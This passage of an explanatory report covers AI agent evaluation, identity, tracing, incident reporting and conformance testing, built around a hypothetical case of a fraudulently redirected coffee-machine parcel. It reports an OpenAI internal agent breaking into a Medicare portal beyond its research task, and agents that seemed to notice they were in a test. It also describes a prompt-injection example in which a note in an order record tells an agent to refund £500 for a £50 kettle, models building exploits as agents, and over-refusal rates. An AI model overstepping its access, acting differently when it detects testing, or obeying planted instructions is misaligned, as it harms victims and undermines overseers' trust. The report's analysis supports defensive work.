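No such formula covers the effect of the harness. Parsing and length limits moved Singapore's GSM8K score by 6.3 points, more than the gap between the shop's two candidates. The comparison is still valid if a fault lowers both scores equally, but faults often affect the two unequally. A short length limit, for example, lowers the score more for a model that writes longer answers.

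### Joint tests of AI agents

The network's second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third exercise tested agents instead of conversations, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

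One half of the third exercise tested two agents, Model A and Model B, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, but several of these were meant for chatbots, so the institutes rewrote requests for advice as instructions to act. They also built simulated tools to replace real websites. They then translated 156 tasks and 132 tools into each of eight languages. The tools were harder to translate because they are programs, and a tool could fail if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool.

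Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average and Model B 23%. An agent failed a task if it carried out a harmful request, refused a harmless one or, in some cases, could not work the tools. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous, overcautious or incompetent. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. Each score comes from a single run of 156 tasks and has a standard error of up to 4 points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

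The institutes also compared two AI judges with human markers. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases on average and were usually more lenient. Some judges passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, while the human markers counted this as partial compliance. If a judge is more lenient towards one model's style, errors at this rate could easily create or hide a gap of 4 points.

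The other half of the exercise measured hacking ability. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), in which a model must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. UK AISI suggested code that translated the models' formats into Inspect's standard messages and tool calls. The institutes agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same basic tools, then changed one setting at a time.

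Most changes had little effect, including using a different prompt, removing one tool and doubling the token limit. But Model E's success rate fell when the temperature rose above 0.85, while Model F's hardly changed. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, but the full report's data show the decline for Model E.) A likely reason is that Model F ran with two further settings that exclude improbable tokens, so the same temperature allowed less randomness. Running two models at the same temperature doesn't make their sampling equivalent if their other settings differ.

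Some tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one task named the file "encrypt.txt", but it was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of a fault in the test environment appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. A more capable agent might have worked around these faults. When several institutes use the same faulty task, their scores can agree and still be too low, so somebody has to read the transcripts to find the fault.

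The institutes have continued testing in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leak data during ordinary work, without any attacker. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the most recent leading models. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

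### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests, rather than a shared set, on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its API and relaxed some external safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

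Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 matched or outperformed the Claude models on many measures. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more false statements. The Claude models would therefore have ranked higher if the test had counted only false statements, but lower if it had counted only correct answers.

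OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company had more access to its own models and knew them better. The rankings are therefore weak evidence, and all of these models are now old. The exercise was more useful for finding problems, because it put each company's models through tests that the company had not designed.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

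CAISI has published several comparisons of Chinese and American models. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks in 2025. CAISI explains its choices in more detail in its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2.

CAISI reached the American models through their developers' APIs or cloud services, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It used an 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version. To check for errors in its setup, it reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It also followed Z.ai's recommended settings and ran most agent tests with Inspect's standard agent. These are some of the capability results, in per cent.

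| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. The columns can therefore be compared with one another but not with scores from other sources.

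The safety results depended strongly on the kind of test. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that required building working software exploits, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the US models did. None of the public attacks with hidden instructions took control of it, but automated attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the closed US models.

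CAISI ran these safety tests on the US models with their companies' filters switched on, and on the Chinese models without added filters. This matches how customers would use a closed model and how someone would run an open one at home. The comparison doesn't show which models have better safety training, because part of the gap may come from the filters. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own API might give different results.

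CAISI is part of the US government, and its results are relevant to American trade and security policy. Outsiders can repeat its public tests using the published weights, but they have to trust CAISI's results on its private tests.

### NIST's drafts and the AILuminate benchmark

NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, is writing voluntary guidance on how to run such tests. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, and NIST took comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The international network's July 2026 guidance builds on NIST's guidance and still refers to the draft.

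Two further drafts cover what a benchmark leaves out. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from August, sets out four stages for designing an assessment around one organisation's own needs. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

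These documents contain advice for evaluators but no common safety test. The industry consortium MLCommons released version 1.0 of such a test, AILuminate, in December 2024. It sends a system single requests in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice, and a group of AI models grades the answers. MLCommons published 12,000 English prompts for practice and kept another 12,000 secret for official tests.

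AILuminate gives each system one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", rather than a percentage. The top grade requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of answers, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. The other grades compare the system's violation rate with that of a reference system built from open models. The grades are easy for a buyer to read, but version 1.0 does not test agents or deliberate jailbreaks. MLCommons published a draft jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, in October 2025.

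### Public tests, hidden tests and local ones

Common tests avoid much repeated work. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database alone would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Common tests also let outsiders check a developer's figures, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

Once a test becomes important, however, developers have a reason to train for it. Sometimes they do so by accident, because the questions are on the internet and end up in the training data. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the model did worse in CAISI's private tests than in DeepSeek's own report. Similarly, GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench but 36 points behind on PortBench. Training on the public questions could explain this difference,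 but so could PortBench's tasks, which are harder and of a different kind.

The usual remedy is to keep the test questions hidden. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that will grade models on data reserved for the purpose. It will begin with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. However, outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes. If Intercode's questions had been hidden, nobody outside the testing team could have noticed the wrong file name. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing old questions when they replace them.

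Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. An evaluator who used only single malicious requests would have rated GLM-5.2 as fairly safe on hacking and missed that it would build attacks when run as an agent. If every regulator and customer had relied on that test, they would all have missed this. The international network also warns that automated scoring encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can mark easily.

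Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the third joint exercise, human markers found at least two English cases for Model A and five for Model B in which the agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. In one case, the agent created a fake identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Using many different tests makes it less likely that they will all miss the same problem, unless they all look artificial.

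The shop can use published scores to decide which models to try, since a large gap on a well-run common test probably reflects a real difference. It should then test two or three of them on its own requests, with its own tools and filters, and keep every answer so it can compare the models request by request. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested models in Batzner and colleagues' database, so the shop may find little published about a less popular model, and its own test may be the only one that covers its kind of work.

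## Following identity, records and incidents across companies

Testing reduces failures, but some will still reach customers, and someone then has to find out what happened. If the agent, its model and its tools belong to different companies, each company has only part of the information. Common formats make that information easier to combine, but they help little if records are missing or a company waits weeks before telling anyone.

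### A stolen coffee machine

Suppose a customer has ordered a £600 coffee machine from the shop. On the morning of delivery, a stranger opens the shop's chat window, gives the customer's name and order number, and claims to have moved. The stranger attaches a picture of an electricity bill with the new address. The shop's agent, which runs on a model from an outside provider, repeats the old address to confirm it and then uses the delivery company's tool to redirect the parcel, so the stranger gets the machine.

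An investigator needs information from all three companies.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model wrote the tool call? | The model provider |
| Which agent made the call? | The shop, and the delivery company if the agent identified itself |
| Who allowed the agent to redirect parcels, and within what limits? | The shop and the delivery company |
| What instructions and messages did the model receive? | The shop, and the provider for any hidden instructions of its own |
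| What did the tool receive and return? | The shop and the delivery company |
| When did each step happen? | All three |

If each company uses its own log format, the entries might look like this.

| Company | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Shop | `09:14:07, chat 5512, order 8841, redirect_parcel, model "support-latest"` |
| Model provider | `09:14:05 UTC, request r-c71f, account 206, model version 2026-11-18` |
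| Delivery company | `10:14, parcel PX-204, address changed, API key 31` |

None of the three entries contains a number from the other two. The delivery company is in a time zone one hour ahead and records times only to the minute. If the agent was handling fifty chats at once, several of the provider's entries could match the shop's. The name "support-latest" will refer to a different model after the next update. The agent and the warehouse staff's software both use the shop's API key 31, so the delivery company cannot tell whether an agent or a person changed the address.

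### Identifying the agent and the person behind it

Relying on shared API keys is a common fault. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, points out that a key does not prove who is calling, because anyone who obtains it can use it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

Existing standards can already do much of this. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity. An extension of OAuth, the permission standard that MCP uses, lets a token name both the user and the program acting for them:

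`{"sub": "customer-7730", "act": {"sub": "shop-returns-agent"}, "aud": "delivery-company"}`

Here "sub" is the customer, "act" is the agent and "aud" is the only company that should accept the token. If the delivery company passes the job to a local driver's agent, a new token can list both agents in order. Another extension, DPoP, makes the caller prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief cannot use a stolen token without that key.

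With such a token, the delivery company's log would identify the shop's returns agent and customer 7730, even though she requested nothing. The shop's software put her name in the token because it accepted the stranger's claim, and every later company would copy the mistake in a valid format. The remedy is a better check at the start, such as requiring customers to log in before changing an address. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes comments to NIST that call for standard ways to bind an agent cryptographically to the person who granted its authority. NIST warns against relying too heavily on that person to approve each step, since people stop reading the requests.

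OAuth is widely used, but its application to agents is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to link an agent's actions to a human authorisation and how to keep its logs safe from tampering. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project it proposed begins with agents inside a single organisation and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later, although those are the ones a delivery company would most want to identify. NIST has since finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens, as it announced in September (NIST, 2026), and published design principles for agent identity in October. The US government had no common system for identifying agents across its agencies in August, according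 to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

Privacy is a serious objection to permanent identifiers. If the customer appears as number 7730 at the delivery company, the payment company and a dozen other shops, those companies can combine their records into a profile of her. The shop can prevent this by giving her a different number at each company and keeping the key that links them. An investigator would then need the shop's help to connect the records, which seems acceptable. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) explores zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an agent prove that it meets a condition, such as having permission to redirect parcels, without revealing anything else about itself or its user.

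### Joining the logs with a shared trace

A trace is the record of one request as it passes through several programs. Each program adds a span, an entry for one operation with its start and end time. OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, provides common tools and field names for recording traces, and most large monitoring products can read its data. A header on each message passes the trace's number from one program to the next, so all three companies could record their entries under the same number.

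OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add fields such as these.

| Field | Value in the coffee machine case |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | support-latest |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | support-2026-11-18 |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | shop-returns-agent |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | redirect_parcel |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call-88 |

The first two fields would show which version the provider reported using, though the provider could have run a different one. The conventions also have fields for the system instructions and the conversation, but software should leave these out by default because they can be long and contain personal data. Without them, the trace would show that the agent redirected the parcel, but not the forged bill that led it to do so. The shop could keep the conversation for a few weeks in separate storage with restricted access and put only a reference to it in the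 trace.

Each company stores its own spans, so an investigator has to ask all three. For security, a company may also start a new trace number when a message arrives from outside, which breaks the link unless it saves the old number. Many companies keep only a sample of traces to save space. If each of the three kept a random 10%, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of requests would have a complete record. The header includes a marker for whether the sender is keeping the trace, and if the other two companies follow it, the share rises to 10%. Companies should keep every trace for actions that move money or goods.

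The AI conventions are newer than the rest of OpenTelemetry. In 2025 they were still officially in development, and the project renamed some fields, so investigators may have to translate between versions. A2A lets agents keep their inner workings private. Xiong and colleagues note that this makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to decide who is liable, and they expect serious use to need fuller audit trails than the protocol guarantees.

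A company can protect trade secrets and still preserve evidence. The delivery company could give the shop a cryptographic hash of its agent's instructions at the time of each job and keep the text private. After an incident, it would show the text to an independent investigator, who could check that it matched the hash.

Hashes also make it harder to rewrite a log. If H is the hash function, each entry gets the value

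hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

so changing one entry changes every later value. If the delivery company sends its latest value to the shop every hour, it cannot later alter older entries without the shop being able to detect it. The method does not catch an entry that was false when the company wrote it. For that, the investigator needs a second record of the same event, such as the shop's signed copy of the tool call. There is often no second record of what happened inside the provider's system.

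In a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that investigations of agents fail unless someone has captured, before an incident, what is needed to reproduce the behaviour. For a language model, that includes the serving stack and its settings. A company that rents its model cannot record most of that information.

### Describing the model behind the version number

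The trace leads to a version number, and the investigator has to find out what that version is. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP. Both can describe an AI model, including its origin, file hashes, training data and known limitations.

Suppose the provider adapted its model from an open-weight one, and the original developer discovers that the open-weight model is unusually easy to fool with forged documents and issues a warning. Customers could use bills of materials to search for every product that contains the model. Otherwise, the shop might never learn that the warning applied to its agent.

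Converting between formats loses some information. SPDX has a field that rates a model's safety risk on a four-step scale, while CycloneDX describes risks mostly in free text, so a converter has to drop the rating or turn it into a sentence. Compressing a model causes a bigger problem because it changes the weights and therefore their hash. Both formats can record that one file came from another, but whoever compressed the model has to enter that information. The developer's bill of materials also doesn't include the instructions and tools that the shop added.

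Software companies use both formats widely for ordinary programs. The fields for AI date from 2023 and 2024, and public model pages usually have a model card, written mostly in prose, instead of a bill of materials. Suppliers often give a full bill of materials only to customers under contract, or leave out the training data as a trade secret.

Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* compared eight policy frameworks in 2024 and found that they often asked for technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets and incident reports, but gave little detail on what these should contain. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has since added a standard documentation form, which marks each item as meant for regulators or for companies that build on the model.

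### Checking where the electricity bill came from

The shop may also want to know whether the picture of the bill was genuine. The two main ways to record where content came from are signed records and watermarks. C2PA, a standard from a coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft, attaches a signed history to a file.

| | C2PA record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | The tool that made the file, later edits and a signature | Usually just a sign that a certain company's AI made the content |
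| Who can read it | Anyone with the file and free software | Whoever has the detector, sometimes only the AI's developer |
| What removes it | A screenshot, or a website that strips hidden data from uploads | Heavy editing, or rewording in the case of text |
| Where it is in use | Adobe's software, OpenAI's image generators and some Leica, Nikon and Sony cameras | Google's image, video and text generators, among others |

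A record showing that an image generator had made the bill would give the shop good reason to refuse the request. The shop could conclude almost nothing from a missing record, because most genuine photographs have none and the stranger could have removed one by taking a screenshot. A valid record can also accompany a false document. If the stranger printed a forged bill and photographed it with a C2PA camera, the signature would correctly confirm that the camera had taken the picture. The shop would therefore be safer sending a confirmation code to the customer's old phone number than relying on any check of the picture.

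C2PA records can raise privacy problems because they may include a photographer's name or location. The standard lets people remove such details, with a note that something is missing.

### Deciding what to report

Companies can exchange lessons from failures informally (information sharing), or they may have to notify an authority (incident reporting). NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, uses these terms. A common format helps with both, because it lets people count similar incidents from different companies.

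The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, covering the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system. The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline. A report on the coffee machine would fit the framework, but investigators could find the related logs only if the shop attached the trace number.

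People using a common form may still disagree about what belongs in it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary US guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions. The stolen coffee machine would probably not count, because a stranger asked for the redirection, but it might if the agent had redirected the parcel unprompted. A database using this definition would therefore leave out many frauds that the OECD's would include.

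The cause may also be unknown when the report is due. According to slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026), AI failures depend closely on the surrounding system and data, and their causes are hard to infer from what observers can see. A reporting system should accept a short first report and let the company correct it later.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay", but the code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets time limits for the first report.

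| Type of incident | Time limit after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The theft of one coffee machine is too small to count, but the shop may still have to report that its agent revealed a customer's home address to a stranger. Under EU data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours to report such a breach to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. One incident can therefore require several reports with different forms, deadlines and recipients. If the forms shared a core set of fields, the shop would at least not have to describe the incident from scratch each time.

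Many of the roles are still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the areas that need more work.

### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament.

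OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

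| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI found and documented the breach while reviewing old test and training runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew of the breach but had not told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia received and checked the report, and the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials were informed |

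OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but may have discovered it earlier, which would make the first period shorter and the second longer. Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

A common report format could have helped mainly in the last nine of the 92 days between the breach and the day the prime minister's office learned of it. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. They then needed until 15 September to confirm the fault, although OpenAI had described it and offered to provide evidence. A standard report with a severity rating and the relevant logs, sent to a channel that somebody watches at all hours, might have saved most of this time.

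OpenAI chose when to write, and 29 days passed before it sent the email. A five-day limit like the EU's, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the email. The EU's own rule probably did not cover an internal agent's breach of an Australian server, and a report under it would have gone to European authorities anyway. The US guidance includes coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but it is voluntary and came out in October. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

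Better records might have shortened the first 54 days, but only if someone had checked them. Identity standards would not have made the agent log in, because it entered through a fault that required no login. OpenAI could have sent all its agents' traffic through a gateway that labelled each request with an identifier and a contact address. Portal staff who noticed strange requests would then have known whom to contact. Preventing the breach would have been better, and the US guidance recommends limiting agents to approved addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway.

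### Stopping a task that another company has taken over

Suppose the real customer phones the shop at 11:00, while the coffee machine is still in a van. The delivery company's agent has passed the job to a local driver's agent. The shop can intervene in several ways, some of which affect agents further along this chain than others.

| What the shop does | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
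| Switches off its own agent | New messages and tool calls from the shop | The redirected delivery |
| Withdraws the agent's token | New calls with that token, at once or when it expires | Work that the delivery company has already accepted |
| Asks the delivery company to cancel | The task, if the company's agent accepts and can still stop it | The driver's job, unless the delivery company passes the request on |
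| Phones the driver | The delivery, if the driver believes the caller | Nothing, if the machine is still in the van |

A withdrawn token may keep working for a while because many servers save time by checking its signature and expiry date without asking the service that issued it. If tokens last an hour and the agent got a new one at 10:59, these servers will accept it until 11:59. The delay can grow along a chain of companies. At 11:58, the delivery company's agent could exchange the token for another that is valid until 12:58, and the driver's agent could do the same at 12:57 and keep its permission until 13:57. With n companies and tokens that last for time T, the delay can approach nT. If no new token may outlast the one it came from, the limit is T again. Servers can also ask the issuer before each important action, which makes withdrawal almost immediate but slows those actions and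 lets the issuer see them.

Withdrawing the shop's permission instantly would still not stop the driver if the delivery company had hired him on its own authority, because the shop did not issue his permission and cannot revoke it. A2A lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, but the other agent may be unable to comply, and the protocol does not require it to cancel work it has passed on. Lambros argues that containing an incident involving agents requires restricting what they are authorised to do rather than isolating parts of a network. In this case, disconnecting the shop's computers would not stop the van, which no longer depends on them.

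*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* proposes a common layer that would withdraw permissions consistently across different agent protocols. The layer would cover only the companies that joined it, and whoever ran it could watch or stop many agents. A false instruction to stop could also do harm, so companies would have to authenticate stop instructions as carefully as they authenticate orders.

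It would be simpler to make permission lapse unless somebody renews it. Just before handover, the driver's software could check with the delivery company that the new address was still valid, and the delivery company could check with the shop. If either failed to answer, the driver would take the parcel back to the depot. This takes a few seconds per delivery and sometimes annoys an honest customer, so the companies might do it only for parcels worth more than, say, £200. Their contracts would also have to state who must pass on a stop request, how quickly, and who pays for the coffee machine if the request isn't passed on in time.

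## How interoperability standards are written and conformity is tested

In the coffee machine case, A2A did not require the delivery company's agent to cancel work it had already passed on. Changing that would require adding a rule to the standard and checking that products follow it. An open project can publish such a rule within months, while an international committee usually takes years. The usual tests then check whether a product's messages follow the rules, so a product can pass them and still pay the same refund twice.

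### From a proposal to a published standard

MCP is an open protocol, so anyone can read the specification, build software for it and propose changes. Suppose an engineer wants every tool call that moves money to carry a unique number, so that a server can recognise a repeated call. Under the rules of Model Context Protocol, the proposal would go through these steps:

1. The engineer writes the proposal and finds a sponsor, a maintainer who guides it through review.
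2. The core maintainers, who control the specification, accept or reject it.
3. Someone builds a working version and writes a conformance test. The sponsor checks a file that lists each requirement beside its test, or beside the reason it has none.
4. The proposal becomes final and enters the next dated version of MCP.

The project added the conformance test requirement because programmers can interpret the same English sentence differently. Tests written after a rule was final had sometimes shown that two supposedly compliant software kits behaved differently. The requirement does not apply to older parts of the protocol, so some of those may still have no test.

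Since December 2025, MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up under the Linux Foundation. Member companies fund the foundation and its board controls the budget, but MCP's maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. Xiong and colleagues think the early move to neutral ownership matters more than the number of members, because interoperability depends on lasting procedures for versions, conformance and changes. However, many maintainers work for companies that sell AI products, so neutral ownership does not make them neutral.

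NLIP, the natural-language protocol, went through a more formal process. According to Xing and colleagues, an open working group began in June 2024 and had a first version by October. Ecma took on the group in December 2024 and adopted the standard a year later. Anyone with technical knowledge could join the open group, which met weekly to build prototypes. The committee that wrote the official text met monthly and was open only to Ecma members. It consisted of four companies (IBM, Hitachi, Red Hat and ServiceNow) and seven universities. Researchers from Microsoft and Cisco could only advise.

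The most formal of the three routes goes through SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its members are countries, represented by their national standards institutes, and each has one vote. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so eight of 30 voting countries can block it.

| | MCP | NLIP at Ecma | ISO/IEC SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
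| Who takes part | Anyone can propose a change | Anyone in the open group, Ecma members in the committee | Experts chosen by national institutes |
| Who decides | Core maintainers | Ecma's full members | Countries |
| Usual time | Months | 18 months for NLIP | 18 to 36 months |
| New versions | Five between November 2024 and July 2026 | New editions when members agree | A review at least every five years |
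| Who pays | Foundation members and the maintainers' employers | Member companies | National institutes, the experts' employers and buyers of the standards |

Revising a standard quickly creates work for developers. MCP's July 2026 release is incompatible with the previous version, so developers have to update their products or support both. ISO/IEC 19941, the cloud standard with the five facets of interoperability, has not changed since 2017. That gives developers stability, but the standard predates today's agents.

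Formal approval has not made NLIP popular. The agent framework AG2 added support for it in April 2026. AG2 had about 1.1 million downloads the month before, only some of which would lead to any use of NLIP. MCP's main software kits get hundreds of times as many downloads as AG2. Neither Anthropic, which created MCP, nor Google, which created A2A, was on the Ecma committee.

### Three tests that answer different questions

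A conformance test checks one product against the text of a standard. An interoperability test connects two products and checks whether they can complete a task together. A safety test checks what happens when something goes wrong or somebody tries to cause harm.

Suppose a payment company sells an MCP server with a refund tool, and the shop's agent uses it.

| Test | What the tester does | What the server does | Result |
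|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Requests the list of tools, then sends one valid refund call and one without an amount | Replies in the right format and reports an error for the second call | Pass |
| Interoperability | Connects the server to two companies' agents and refunds a test order from each | Completes both refunds | Pass |
| Safety, with an error | Cuts the connection after the server has paid £50 but before the agent hears back, so the agent tries again | Pays another £50 | Fail |
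| Safety, with misuse | Puts a note in the order record telling the agent to refund £500 for a £50 kettle | Receives a valid request from the agent and pays £500 | Fail |

In both safety tests, every message follows the protocol. The server pays twice in one because it treats the second call as a new refund, and it pays £500 in the other because nobody gave it a limit.

If MCP adopted the engineer's proposal for unique numbers, a conformance test could check for them, and a server that used them properly would no longer pay twice. A standard can therefore include some safety requirements once people understand the failure well enough to write a rule. Writing a rule for the planted note is much harder, because no message format shows whether a refund is justified. The payment company or the shop has to set a limit and test it.

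Two products can both conform to a standard and still fail to work together if one relies on an optional feature that the other lacks. Conversely, two products that make the same mistake may work together until a customer connects a third that doesn't make it.

### What the MCP and A2A tests cover

According to Model Context Protocol, MCP's conformance suite tests a client by starting a server, recording the client's messages and comparing them with the specification. It tests a server by connecting to it as a client.

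The project uses the results to rank its official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build MCP products. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements, among others.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| Support for new features | Before the new version comes out | Within 6 months | No commitment |
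| Critical bugs fixed | Within 7 days | Within two weeks | No requirement |

An SDK can score 100% without passing every test, because the calculation leaves out pending, skipped and disputed tests, as well as tests of experimental features. No tier requires extensions, such as the one for long-running tasks. At Tier 2, an SDK may fail one test in five, and a failed login test counts no more than any other. Maintainers assess their own SDK, and a working group then approves the tier. If tests keep failing for four weeks, the group can move the SDK to a lower tier.

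The MCP Java SDK has published these results.

| Part tested | Scenarios passed | Individual checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 31 of 31 | 44 of 44 |
| Client | 3 of 4 | 9 of 10 |
| Authorisation | 15 of 15 | 195 of 195 |

The client passed 75% of its scenarios but 90% of its checks. Judged on its own against the 80% threshold, it would fail if scenarios were counted and pass if checks were, so a pass rate needs to specify which it counts. The results include tests for the November 2025 version of MCP and may not hold for the July 2026 version.

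Tests can also be wrong. mcpkit is an independent MCP implementation, and its *Conformance Coverage* reports 25 passes and one failure on the new stateless messages. The developer blames the test, which differs from the software on whether one field should hold a list or an object. Under MCP's rules, the specification takes priority over the test. An implementer can dispute a test by citing the relevant part of the specification, and the core maintainers settle the dispute if nobody else can.

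The authorisation checks are valuable because login flaws are common in MCP servers. But the tiers rate official SDKs, and a developer can still introduce a flaw when building a server with a Tier 1 SDK. Anyone can run the suite on a finished product, but the project does not require this, or any security tests beyond what each rule in the specification demands.

The suite does not cover some safety advice. For example, the messages do not show whether an application has a "refuse" button for tool calls, so a buyer who wants one has to check the application itself. The project lets authors exclude such requirements from testing if they record the reason.

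A2A has a similar suite, the Technology Compatibility Kit. The 2025 version tested the mandatory rules for every agent, and tested optional features only if the agent's card listed them. It could show that the courier's agent reports the state of a task correctly, but not that the agent sends a van on the right day. Xiong and colleagues list how to check agent cards at scale as an open question for A2A. They also ask how engineers can find the cause of a failed task when the protocol shows only the task's state.

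### NIST's initiative on agent standards

CAISI, the US testing centre at NIST, launched a programme for agent standards on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives two reasons: people may not adopt agents they cannot trust, and agents that cannot work together would divide the market. The programme has three "pillars", which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail.

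| Pillar | What the US government does |
|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, and it promotes US leadership in international standards bodies |
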